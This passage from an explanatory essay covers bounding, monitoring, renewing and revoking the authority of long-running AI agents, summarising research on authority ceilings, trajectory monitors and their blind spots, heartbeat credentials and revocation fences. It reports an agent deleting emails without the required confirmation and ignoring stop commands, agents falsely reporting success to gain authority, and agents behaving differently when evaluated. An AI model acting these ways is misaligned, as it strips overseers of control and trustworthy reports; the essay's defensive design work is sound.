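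A cancelled programme doesn't clearly match any of the six kinds of change, because neither the agent nor the phase of its work has changed. The company could add "the programme has ended" to the changes that end the grant, but the monitor would still have to receive notice of the cancellation.

### The ceiling and the theorem

While the grant survives, the software around the agent may propose more or less authority as the task develops. The monitor applies one rule:

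active authority = proposed authority ∩ *B*

The symbol ∩ means what the two sets have in common. If *B* lets the agent read catalogues, order samples and cancel orders, and the software proposes ordering samples and signing contracts, only ordering samples becomes active. Proposals that only reduce authority always go through. Any other proposal needs a kind of evidence that the grant specifies in advance.

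Zhang and Zhang prove that every protected effect then falls within some ceiling that a user issued. The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
2. An action never does more than its request states.
3. All active authority, including that of sub-agents, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

The proof is a short chain:

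actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ *B*

Each ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The first link is probably the hardest to guarantee in practice. If a supplier's "order sample" function also signs the company up for monthly deliveries, the effect exceeds the request, so the chain no longer holds.

The theorem limits what kinds of effect the agent can have, but does not guarantee that those effects are worth having. For example, another $400 sample is still within the ceiling after the cancellation. Zhang and Zhang do not claim that permitted actions serve the user's intent. Their paper is formal and reports no experiments, but they propose measuring how often grants survive real changes, how often harmless changes suspend them, and how often users have to approve again.

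### Why an agent's own success can't raise the ceiling

An agent that earns more authority by doing well can gain it falsely if it reports its own results. Suppose the purchasing agent starts with an order limit of $200, which rises to its ceiling of $500 after three samples pass inspection. If the agent reports the inspections itself, it can report three passes whether or not anyone inspected anything, and an attacker who controls the agent can make it do so. The company can therefore rely only on the $500 limit.

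If an independent laboratory has to sign the inspection reports, the limit stays at $200 until the laboratory signs. Zhang and Zhang conclude that evidence can guarantee a limit below the ceiling only if it includes something the agent can't produce. Their examples are outside attestations, tests that the agent can't run on itself, and a person's signature.

Suppose good results could also raise the ceiling, first to $1,000 and then to $5,000. The guaranteed limit would then be the highest level the agent could reach through its own reports, however little authority it started with. Zhang and Zhang therefore allow only a new grant from the user to change *B*.

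Self-reported results can still be useful below the ceiling. They may keep an honest but incompetent agent from placing large orders, and if they are wrong, the agent gains no more authority than the manager already accepted. Zhang and Zhang also suggest removing permissions that the agent hasn't used recently, since authority otherwise tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Removing them reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes, but an agent that earned a permission once can usually earn it again.

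The same reasoning applies to time. If a lease renews whenever the agent reports progress, only the final deadline is guaranteed to end it.

### What can show that a run still serves its task

No single source covers every reason to end the purchasing run:

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report | The agent | What the agent claims to have done | Mistakes and false claims |
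| Gateway log | The company | Orders and spending | Whether anyone wants the result |
| Project database | Project staff | Whether the programme is active | News that nobody has entered |
| Sample test | The laboratory | Whether a part meets the specification | Whether the company still needs it |
| Confirmation | The manager | Whether she wants the run to continue | Facts that she hasn't heard |

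The company could renew the lease only if the database lists the programme as active, the gateway's log contains no final order from the agent, and a recent sample has passed its test. All three conditions could hold even when another quote isn't worth getting, so the stopping rule would still need an estimate of the next step's benefit.

Past performance is weaker evidence than it may seem. Shajari points out that an agent might recognise when somebody is evaluating it and behave differently at other times. The evaluation results would then be a poor guide to what the agent does on a real task, even if they were authentic, recent and gathered under the right conditions.

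### Monitors that judge the whole run

An agent can drift from its task through a series of reasonable steps. Zhang and Zhang cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which agents became less safe simply by accumulating experience. In other studies they cite, attackers used locally correct experiences to teach an agent harmful general rules. Such changes are hard to notice in a single action.

He, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this difficulty in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*. They collected cases in which an agent used ordinary system tools for a purpose the user hadn't authorized, then tried nine ways of scoring individual steps, with three models as evaluators. The best combination of scoring method and model reached 73% on a scale where random guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. The results rose to between 97% and 99% when the evaluators instead scored each completed run on whether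 the agent had stayed within its role, pursued the right goal and relied on proper evidence.

Their online monitor applies these three criteria while the run is still going. It begins by listing what the agent has to accomplish to finish the task. After each step, a language model fills in a structured form, covering for instance whether the step goes beyond the task and what evidence supports it. Fixed rules then turn the form into a score, which accumulates over the run:

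new total = γ × old total + deviation at this step

The factor γ determines how quickly old deviations fade. Several small deviations can therefore raise an alarm even if each one would be acceptable alone.

For the main test, He and colleagues built 248 runs from desktop tasks, questions about company accounts and queries of hospital records. Of these runs, 80 were normal, 81 drifted, and 87 looked consistent while the agent left work undone, relied on weak evidence or kept going after it had finished. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of bad runs the monitor caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. With the two larger models, F1 for drift exceeded 93% in all three domains, and the monitor raised no alarm on at least 95.8% of normal runs.

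They also swapped a run's task description for a different one while keeping its actions the same. The monitor's score nearly always went up. This is good evidence that it compares the actions with the task and doesn't just react to unusual behaviour.

The monitor did much worse on the runs that only looked consistent. Its median F1 was 18.2%, with a range from zero to 98.4%. The best result came from desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows that the work is complete, so extra steps stand out. But when an agent rereads company accounts, the monitor can't easily distinguish careful checking from pointless repetition.

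This weakness matters for the purchasing agent because it might keep acting after completing its task. The company could make completion more visible by having the agent record its chosen supplier in the project database. But a monitor that sees only the task description and the agent's actions could not detect the cancellation.

Three existing monitors asked a model for a general safety verdict based on one step, a few steps or the complete record. They detected almost none of the runs that only looked consistent, so looking at more of the run did not solve the problem. Another monitor caught many of these runs but also flagged 96.6% of normal ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because these monitors were built to find safety violations rather than departures from a task.

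OpenAI also gave an account of monitoring sequences of actions in July 2026, so interest in this approach isn't limited to academic researchers.

### False alarms over a long run

The highest false alarm rate in He and colleagues' main results for the larger models is 4.2%. If a company has 1,000 runs and ten of them drift, a monitor with that rate would raise about 42 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten drifting runs, about four in five of its alarms would be false.

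False alarms could be a bigger problem in longer runs. The test runs averaged only 7.9 steps. If a 400-step run behaved like 50 separate eight-step runs, each with a 4.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 88%. He and colleagues didn't measure this, and the real figure could be much lower if the alarms tend to occur together. Their cases were also constructed, so they don't show how often agents drift in ordinary use.

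A company can make false alarms less disruptive by choosing a mild response. An alarm might shorten the next lease or prompt a question to the manager, while the agent continues to read catalogues. If every alarm ended the run, people would probably switch the monitor off.

### When the verdict comes after the money has gone

Some of the best evidence arrives late. Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, gives a hypothetical example from advertising. A brand gives an agent a budget of $200,000, and the agent moves $1,000 an hour into a new mix of television and retail advertising. The first useful sales results take 48 hours:

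$1,000 per hour × 48 hours = $48,000

Although this amount is well within the agent's budget, the agent commits it before anyone can judge the change. Even then, the results are an estimate with a margin of error.

Popov recommends a separate *risk budget* for changes that nobody has yet validated. In his example, the budget is $12,000 and results take 48 hours. The agent could spend $1,000 an hour for 12 hours and then wait 36 hours for the results, or spend $250 an hour for the full 48 hours. The two sides should agree beforehand on what results would justify spending more, and the agent should pause if the evidence is late. It also mustn't be able to reset its spending total by moving the money to another channel or passing the work to a second agent.

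The example is invented and comes from an opinion column, but the arithmetic applies to any agent that can spend money faster than it gets results. Suppose a laboratory needs two days to test each of the purchasing agent's samples. The agent could order all ten $500 samples on Monday and spend its entire budget before getting any results. If the company allowed only $1,000 of untested samples at a time, the agent could order two on Monday and two more on Wednesday. The company would lose less if the first suppliers were unsuitable, but it would have tested only four samples by Friday.

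Shorter leases don't help with this kind of delay. With four-hour leases and results after 48 hours, the lease would come up for renewal 11 times before any results arrived. Those renewals could depend on whether the company still needed the part, but not on whether the samples were any good. Popov adds that some goals take months to assess, and that judging them by early sales figures would end useful work too soon.

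Whoever decides on renewal should also have no stake in the spending. As Popov points out, a vendor that earns a share of what the agent spends loses money each time the agent pauses.

### Asking a person to renew

A person can use information that no database contains. The manager might know that the director is about to cancel the programme, or that another department has found a supplier. A request for renewal prompts her to reconsider the task, which may be its main advantage over a single approval on Monday.

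The difficulty is the number of requests. If a manager with 40 new tasks a week also had to renew each one four times, she would have another 160 requests to answer. Zhang and Zhang, like South, connect repeated confirmation with fatigue.

The evidence from agents is suggestive but not conclusive. In Anthropic's study, experienced users used automatic approval more, which could be a sign of fatigue, but they also interrupted the agent more often.

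A strong objection to renewal is that frequent checks become a formality. Suppose the manager notices that a task has lost its purpose with probability *p* each time the system asks her. If the system asks every *T* hours, and each answer is independent of the last, the run continues on average for:

*T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) hours

If she answers one question per eight-hour working day and notices the problem 90% of the time, a pointless run lasts about 4.9 working hours. If the system asks every hour and she notices only 10% of the time, the run lasts 9.5 working hours, even though she answers eight times as many questions. The difference could be larger in practice, because someone who approves without reading today will probably do so again tomorrow.

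A lease protects the company if the manager ignores a renewal request, since the run then ends, but not if she clicks "renew" without reading it. People may learn to renew without reading because ignoring requests stops work they want.

The company can send fewer requests by having software handle the routine checks and ask a person only when the task enters a new phase, the evidence weakens or a day has passed. Each request should state what has changed. A manager may approve "Renew purchasing agent?" without thinking, while "The agent has spent $3,200 and wants to order another $400 sample. Does the programme still need this part?" gives her a specific question to consider. The director may be a better person to ask about the programme, because a manager who hasn't heard about the cancellation would renew the lease in good faith.

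The company could also test the checks by occasionally including a renewal request for a task that has already ended. If the manager renews six out of ten of these, *p* is roughly 40%, and asking her more often is unlikely to be the best way to improve the system.

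## Stopping a run and showing that it has stopped

At 14:05 on Wednesday, the manager hears about the cancellation and tells the purchasing agent to stop. An engineer then cancels the task, ends the agent's process and revokes its token. All of this works, but the $400 order still goes out at 15:00 because the company's ordering system accepted it that morning and can send it without the agent.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, compare several of these steps with *quiescence*, the state in which no further effect can occur under a withdrawn authority:

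| Step | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Stop message | The model has another piece of text to read | The model ignores it, misreads it or reads it too late |
| Cancelling the task | The software running the task has accepted a request to stop | A tool finishes what it was doing, and sub-agents carry on |
| Ending the process | One program on one machine has stopped | Sub-agents, timers and queued orders continue elsewhere |
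| Revoking the token | The authorization server no longer honours that token | Tokens derived from it may still work, and accepted orders go out |
| Quiescence | The withdrawn authority can produce no new effect | Effects accepted earlier stand, and work under other approvals continues |

### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails without asking. In a post on X that PC Gamer reproduces, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she repeatedly told the agent to stop before terminating it from the Mac mini.

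Yue said that the agent had lost her instruction during *context compaction*. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it summarises the older parts of a long conversation, and the summary can leave out an instruction. The database describes an attempt to delete emails, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds. Both accounts rely on what Yue reported.

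Her approval rule and stop commands were both text for the model to interpret, so they depended on a model that was already misbehaving. Ending the process worked because the deletions came from one program on a computer she could reach. A button on her phone that ended the process without involving the model would also have stopped the deletions.

A stop message can still be useful because an agent that obeys it can withdraw orders, tell its sub-agents to stop and write down what it has left unfinished. It can't do any of this once its process has ended. The company could send the message first and end the process 30 seconds later, whatever the agent replies.

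### What cancellation does in practice

Cancelling a task usually means asking the software that runs it to stop. Zhu and Wang point out that two protocols agents use to hand over work, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, treat cancellation as cooperative. The reply confirms that the other side has accepted or attempted the request. It can hardly guarantee that the work has stopped, since remote work may already be impossible to stop.

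*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested what cancellation and similar controls do in six open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Each test was a small program with no language model, so the result depended only on the framework. The program recorded when a tool produced its effect, and Khan compared that with when the framework reported that the run had stopped.

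In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread (work that a program carries on alongside its main task) produced its effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In three of those frameworks, Khan also tested the same kind of tool as asynchronous code, which the program can interrupt at regular points, and it stopped cleanly. In the JavaScript framework, even asynchronous code kept going. Whether the purchasing agent's "place order" tool stops on cancellation could therefore depend on how a programmer wrote it, which the manager has no way of knowing.

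Timeouts varied more. Some frameworks reported a timeout, but the action still took effect afterwards. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished. OpenAI's kit rejected timeouts on tools it couldn't interrupt, which seems the most transparent of these designs because developers learn about the limitation before relying on the timeout.

Approval pauses had a similar weakness. If an agent attempted two actions in one step and one triggered a request for approval, the other went ahead during the pause. This happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. Even if the manager rejected the whole plan within a second, the other action could already have run.

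Of 1,200 runs with four language models on one of these frameworks, 215 produced an effect during the pause. Khan chose the tasks to provoke the problem, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time. Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures, including a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None describes an action that went ahead while somebody was deciding whether to approve it, although users may not notice when this happens.

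Khan largely accepts the argument that the frameworks never promised to block everything, and describes the problem as a mismatch between what the controls do and what their names and documentation lead people to expect. Someone who presses "cancel" to prevent a payment is relying on that expectation.

Khan's remedy is to route every effect through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds effects during a pause, discards rejected ones, detects repeats, and blocks anything that arrives after a cancellation. With the gate, none of the 1,200 runs produced an effect during the pause, and each action took about a millisecond longer. Khan created both the gate and the tests, and the result holds only if no tool can bypass the gate.

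Software designed to survive crashes doesn't solve the problem by itself. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records a program's progress so that the program can resume after a failure. Temporal avoided repeating completed work, but a tool that didn't regularly report back still finished its task after the cancellation. An otherwise identical tool that did report back received the cancellation and stopped.

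### Ending the process, revoking the token

If the engineer ends the purchasing agent's process at 14:05, the agent can't choose any more actions. Its sub-agents may still be running on other machines, where the only sign of the shutdown is that their parent no longer replies. Many companies also run software that automatically restarts failed processes. This could bring the agent back with its saved plan and outstanding orders, so the engineer has to mark the run as finished before ending the process.

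Revoking an agent's token stops whatever the agent does with that token, though some servers may keep accepting it for a while. But the agent may have used the token to obtain others. Some kinds of token let an agent make a narrower version for a sub-agent without contacting the authorization server, which then has no record of the copy. South calls revocation in such systems a largely unsolved problem, because there is no clear way to pass it down a chain of these tokens. Limiting the number of operations each token permits is a partial solution. If a sub-agent's token allowed 20 operations, that sub-agent could take at most 20 unwanted actions with it, even if revocation came late.

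Under the model in *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a problem with the purchasing agent could restrict its sub-agents immediately, before anyone revokes their credentials. A problem with a sub-agent could also prompt a review of the parent's work that depends on that sub-agent.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

A *heartbeat* is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. An ordinary monitoring protocol labels a program "unreachable" when its heartbeats stop arriving. The label warns the operators but does not restrict the program, which may be working normally despite a broken connection. A purchasing sub-agent with that label could still place orders.

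*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) ends a sub-agent's authority when its parent agent stops sending heartbeats. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current ten-second period and sends it to its sub-agents. To place an order, a sub-agent has to present its own signature and a recent heartbeat from its parent. The gateway checks both using its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. It doesn't need to contact a central server, so a network failure can't prevent a revocation from taking effect.

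When the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old. The longest that a sub-agent can continue is:

delay ≤ *W* + Δ + ε

*W* is the greatest age at which the gateway accepts a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's. The bound includes Δ because the gateway counts in whole intervals, which can extend a heartbeat's permitted age by as much as one interval. With *W* = 30 seconds, Δ = 10 seconds and clocks that agree to within a second, the bound is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. If the engineer ended the purchasing agent's process at 14:05:00, the gateway would reject every request from its sub-agents by 14:05:41. A sub-agent working at ten actions a minute could take about seven actions in that time.

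The design depends on clocks because they replace the central server. If the gateway's clock is 30 seconds slow, old heartbeats look fresh and the delay can reach 70 seconds. The guarantee fails if a slow clock is off by more than *W*. If the clock is fast, the gateway rejects good heartbeats, which stops useful work but creates no extra risk. Deochake considers relying on clocks instead of a server a good exchange, since ordinary time synchronisation keeps clocks within a tenth of a second of each other, while a network can fail completely without warning.

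Deochake tested the design with five sub-agents that used a real language model. With ordinary OAuth tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds after their parent stopped, and their tokens would have worked for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. In another test, a sub-agent was instructed to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It made ten attempts, all of which failed.

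Deochake's main result is a delay 90 times shorter than OAuth's, which compares 40 seconds with a 60-minute token. Compared with credentials that last five minutes, the delay is 7.5 times shorter. In one stress test with three levels of agents, cutting off the lowest one took 8.16 seconds, slightly more than the stated bound of eight. The extra time may be a measuring delay, but Deochake counts the test as a pass.

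The published proof covers a parent and its direct sub-agents, and the gateway checks only the direct parent's heartbeat. In deeper hierarchies, the design seems to rely on each agent in the middle to stop sending heartbeats once its own parent stops. That worked in a test with 49 agents on four levels, where all 48 below the top lost access within 16 seconds. The parent's signing key also has to stay secret. A thief who copied it could produce heartbeats indefinitely, and the company would have to contact every gateway to withdraw the key. Deochake recommends keeping it in protected hardware.

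Missed heartbeats can also end useful work. If the purchasing agent crashes on Tuesday, its sub-agents lose their access even though the company still needs the part. Lost messages are a smaller problem, because a sub-agent has to miss several in a row before losing access. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten went missing, the system refused only 0.15% of legitimate requests.

A heartbeat shows that the parent is running, but not whether anyone wants the result. After the cancellation, the purchasing agent would keep sending heartbeats until somebody stopped it, and Deochake assumes that a person or a monitor will notice that it needs to be stopped. This control also wouldn't stop the $400 order, because the sub-agent that queued it doesn't have to authenticate again at 15:00.

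### Withdrawing one approval everywhere

Zhu and Wang's protocol is meant to establish that nothing more can happen under one particular approval, which they call a *root* because the run's other authority derives from it. Suppose the manager's approval is in its seventh epoch, or version. The company would end it as follows:

1. At 14:05 a central record retires epoch 7. In the same step it fixes a list of every system in which that authority could still produce an effect, and a list of the messages already in transit.
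2. From that moment, nobody can use epoch 7 to issue a token, create a sub-agent or enlarge a permission.
3. The company identifies the work that depends on epoch 7, including sub-agents' tasks, queued orders, timers and reservations.
4. Each system that accepts effects installs a *fence*, a check that rejects anything under epoch 7. Here, the ordering system and both suppliers each need one.
5. Each system reports which effects it accepted before its fence was up, with a signed receipt for each, and what has happened to the remaining work.
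6. A verifier matches the messages that left one system with those that reached another, and then gives its answer.

Retiring the epoch doesn't stop work that is already authorized, and the suppliers can't all install their fences at the same moment. If one supplier installs its fence at 14:06 and the other at 14:12, an order under epoch 7 that reaches the second supplier at 14:09 is still valid. The protocol records this order as one that was not prevented. By 14:13 both fences are in place, so any order under epoch 7 that arrives then fails.

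Messages in transit need separate treatment because every system can truthfully report that it has nothing to do while an order is still on its way. The gateway might check its outgoing messages just after sending an order, and the supplier might check its incoming ones just before receiving it. Both would find nothing. The protocol therefore gives each message its own identifier and requires that:

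messages sent under epoch 7 = messages accepted, rejected or expired

The two sides have to match message by message. With totals alone, one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

Zhu and Wang place the fence at the last point where a system can still refuse an effect. If the ordering system makes its last check when the $400 order enters the queue, the order counts as already accepted. The company could then receive a valid certificate of quiescence at 14:30 even though the order goes out at 15:00, unless the system checks again before releasing the order or someone withdraws it.

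### Three possible answers

The verifier returns *quiescent* only if every fence is in place, every message has an outcome, and all work that depended on epoch 7 has ended, has a receipt or has moved to another valid approval. It returns *not quiescent* if it finds a live task or an unmatched message, regardless of what evidence is missing, so a single live order is enough even if another supplier hasn't replied. If it finds no such problem but some evidence is missing, it returns *indeterminate*.

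Waiting never changes either of the other answers to "quiescent". Suppose a supplier takes orders by email and cannot install a fence or report what is outstanding. The company would see the same silence whether the supplier had discarded its last order or was about to fill it. Zhu and Wang prove that in this case no verifier can always give the right answer, and that "indeterminate" is the only safe answer. A small company may still find that answer useful, since it then knows which supplier to phone.

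The strict requirements may make it hard to show that a run has stopped. If one supplier is permanently unreachable, the certificate may never be issued, and the proof holds only if the list of systems is complete and none of them can be bypassed. A company that routes all its orders through one gateway has a much easier task, because a single fence there blocks every new order. The company then has to account only for the orders the gateway has already sent.

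### Work that somebody else has approved

Suppose the manufacturer's repair department uses one of the same sub-agents to find spare parts. Shutting down the sub-agent completely would stop the repair department's work, which is unrelated to the cancelled programme. But if the company leaves the sub-agent running without further checks, the purchasing run's remaining orders might go out under the repair department's authority.

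Zhu and Wang's solution is to record, for each piece of work, every set of approvals that would be enough to justify it, and which of these sets the work is actually using. Let *A* be the manager's approval and *B* the repair department's:

- If the sets are {*A*} and {*B*}, either approval is enough. Work that uses *A* can move to *B* after *A* ends.
- If the only set is {*A*, *B*}, the work needs both approvals and has to stop when either ends.

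If the repair department had separately approved a sample of the same part, the $400 order could move to *B* and go ahead. *B* must be current, and the move needs a new authorization decision and can't change the order or widen what the work may do. Relabeling the order from *A* to *B* wouldn't be enough, because anyone could then continue cancelled work under another department's name.

Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that withdraws one link in a chain of delegation but keeps access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. Zhu and Wang also ask what happens to orders and messages sent before the link was cut.

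### Seventeen tests on one computer

Zhu and Wang tested their protocol with 17 cases in a local program. In the central comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an effect when the controller asked it to cancel. The worker confirmed the cancellation and then submitted the effect anyway:

| Controls in place | Executions | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
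| Epoch retired, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Epoch retired and fence installed | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, after a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, from a process with an outdated copy of the records | 1 | Rejected |

The worker and its effect were the same in the first three rows, so the difference in results came from the fence. All 17 cases had the outcome Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand, including two in which missing evidence had to lead to "indeterminate". A separately written checker reached the same result in all 17 cases. It also rejected all 44 altered records, even though Zhu and Wang had recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the alterations would not be obvious.

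These tests involved no real providers, network requests or payments, and the program's "effects" were entries in a file. The results are good evidence that the rules work as designed in those cases, but they don't show that a supplier, a cloud service or an email provider would agree to install a fence, or would install it correctly. The proof doesn't show this either, because it assumes working fences.

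### Half-finished work

Confirming that a run is "quiescent" doesn't undo what it has already done. When the purchasing run stops, a sample may be in the post, a laboratory test booked and a drawing in a supplier's files. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count a partly completed purchase among the lasting state an agent leaves behind. They surveyed 435 works and found more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve such state than on how they recover from it or give it up.

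A *compensating action* makes up for an earlier effect without erasing it:

| Step already taken | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| $400 order in the queue | Withdraw it | Nothing |
| $300 sample in the post | Return it | Postage, perhaps a fee |
| Laboratory test booked | Cancel the booking | Perhaps a late charge |
| Drawing sent to a supplier | Ask the supplier to delete it | The supplier has seen it |

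Database researchers worked out a systematic version in the 1980s. Garcia-Molina and Salem's *Sagas* (1987) divides a long job into steps *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and pairs each with a compensating action *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the job stops after the second step, the system carries out:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁

The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. If *T*₁ orders the sample and *T*₂ books its test, the company should cancel the test before returning the sample. Otherwise the laboratory might charge for a test it can't carry out.

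Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate workflow with its own approval, like the second mission, in which the purchasing agent is allowed only to cancel orders. Cancellation requests need identifiers, as orders do, so that the supplier can recognise a repeat.

Undoing everything automatically would sometimes be a mistake. The repair department might want the $300 sample, and returning it could cost more than keeping it. Finishing a step can also be safer than reversing it. If an agent has moved 990 of 1,000 supplier records to a new database when it is told to stop, moving the last ten probably does less harm than leaving the records in two places. The company should decide in advance where such a job may stop.

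It should also mark the steps that nobody can reverse. For each tool, a developer could record whether its effect is free to undo, can be undone at a cost or before a deadline, or is permanent. Khan defines the moment an effect happens as the point after which the tool can no longer take the action back by itself, such as when an email leaves for delivery or a request takes a payment. The mark should go at that point rather than on the preparation before it.

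An agent that knows which steps are permanent can leave them until late in the task. Suppose it has six possible suppliers. If it starts by sending drawings to all of them, six firms will still have the drawings after a stop. If it first asks about capacity and price range, and four firms drop out, only two ever receive the drawings. Sellers often handle payments in a similar way, reserving the money first and taking it later, so a stop between the two steps costs the buyer little or nothing.

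### The duty to allow interruption in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

The duty doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. An agent that buys samples of parts would probably fall into neither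 group, but one that screens job applicants could well be in the first.

Deochake argues that heartbeat-bound credentials implement Article 14, because stopping the top agent cuts off all the others within a known time. This helps with interruption but doesn't by itself bring the work to a safe state. A sub-agent that loses its access after moving 990 of 1,000 records leaves the records split between two places. The Act doesn't mention queues, sub-agents or fences, so it leaves open how much has to stop when somebody presses a stop button. A button that only cancelled the task in one of the frameworks Khan tested would be hard to defend if a payment went out a few seconds later.
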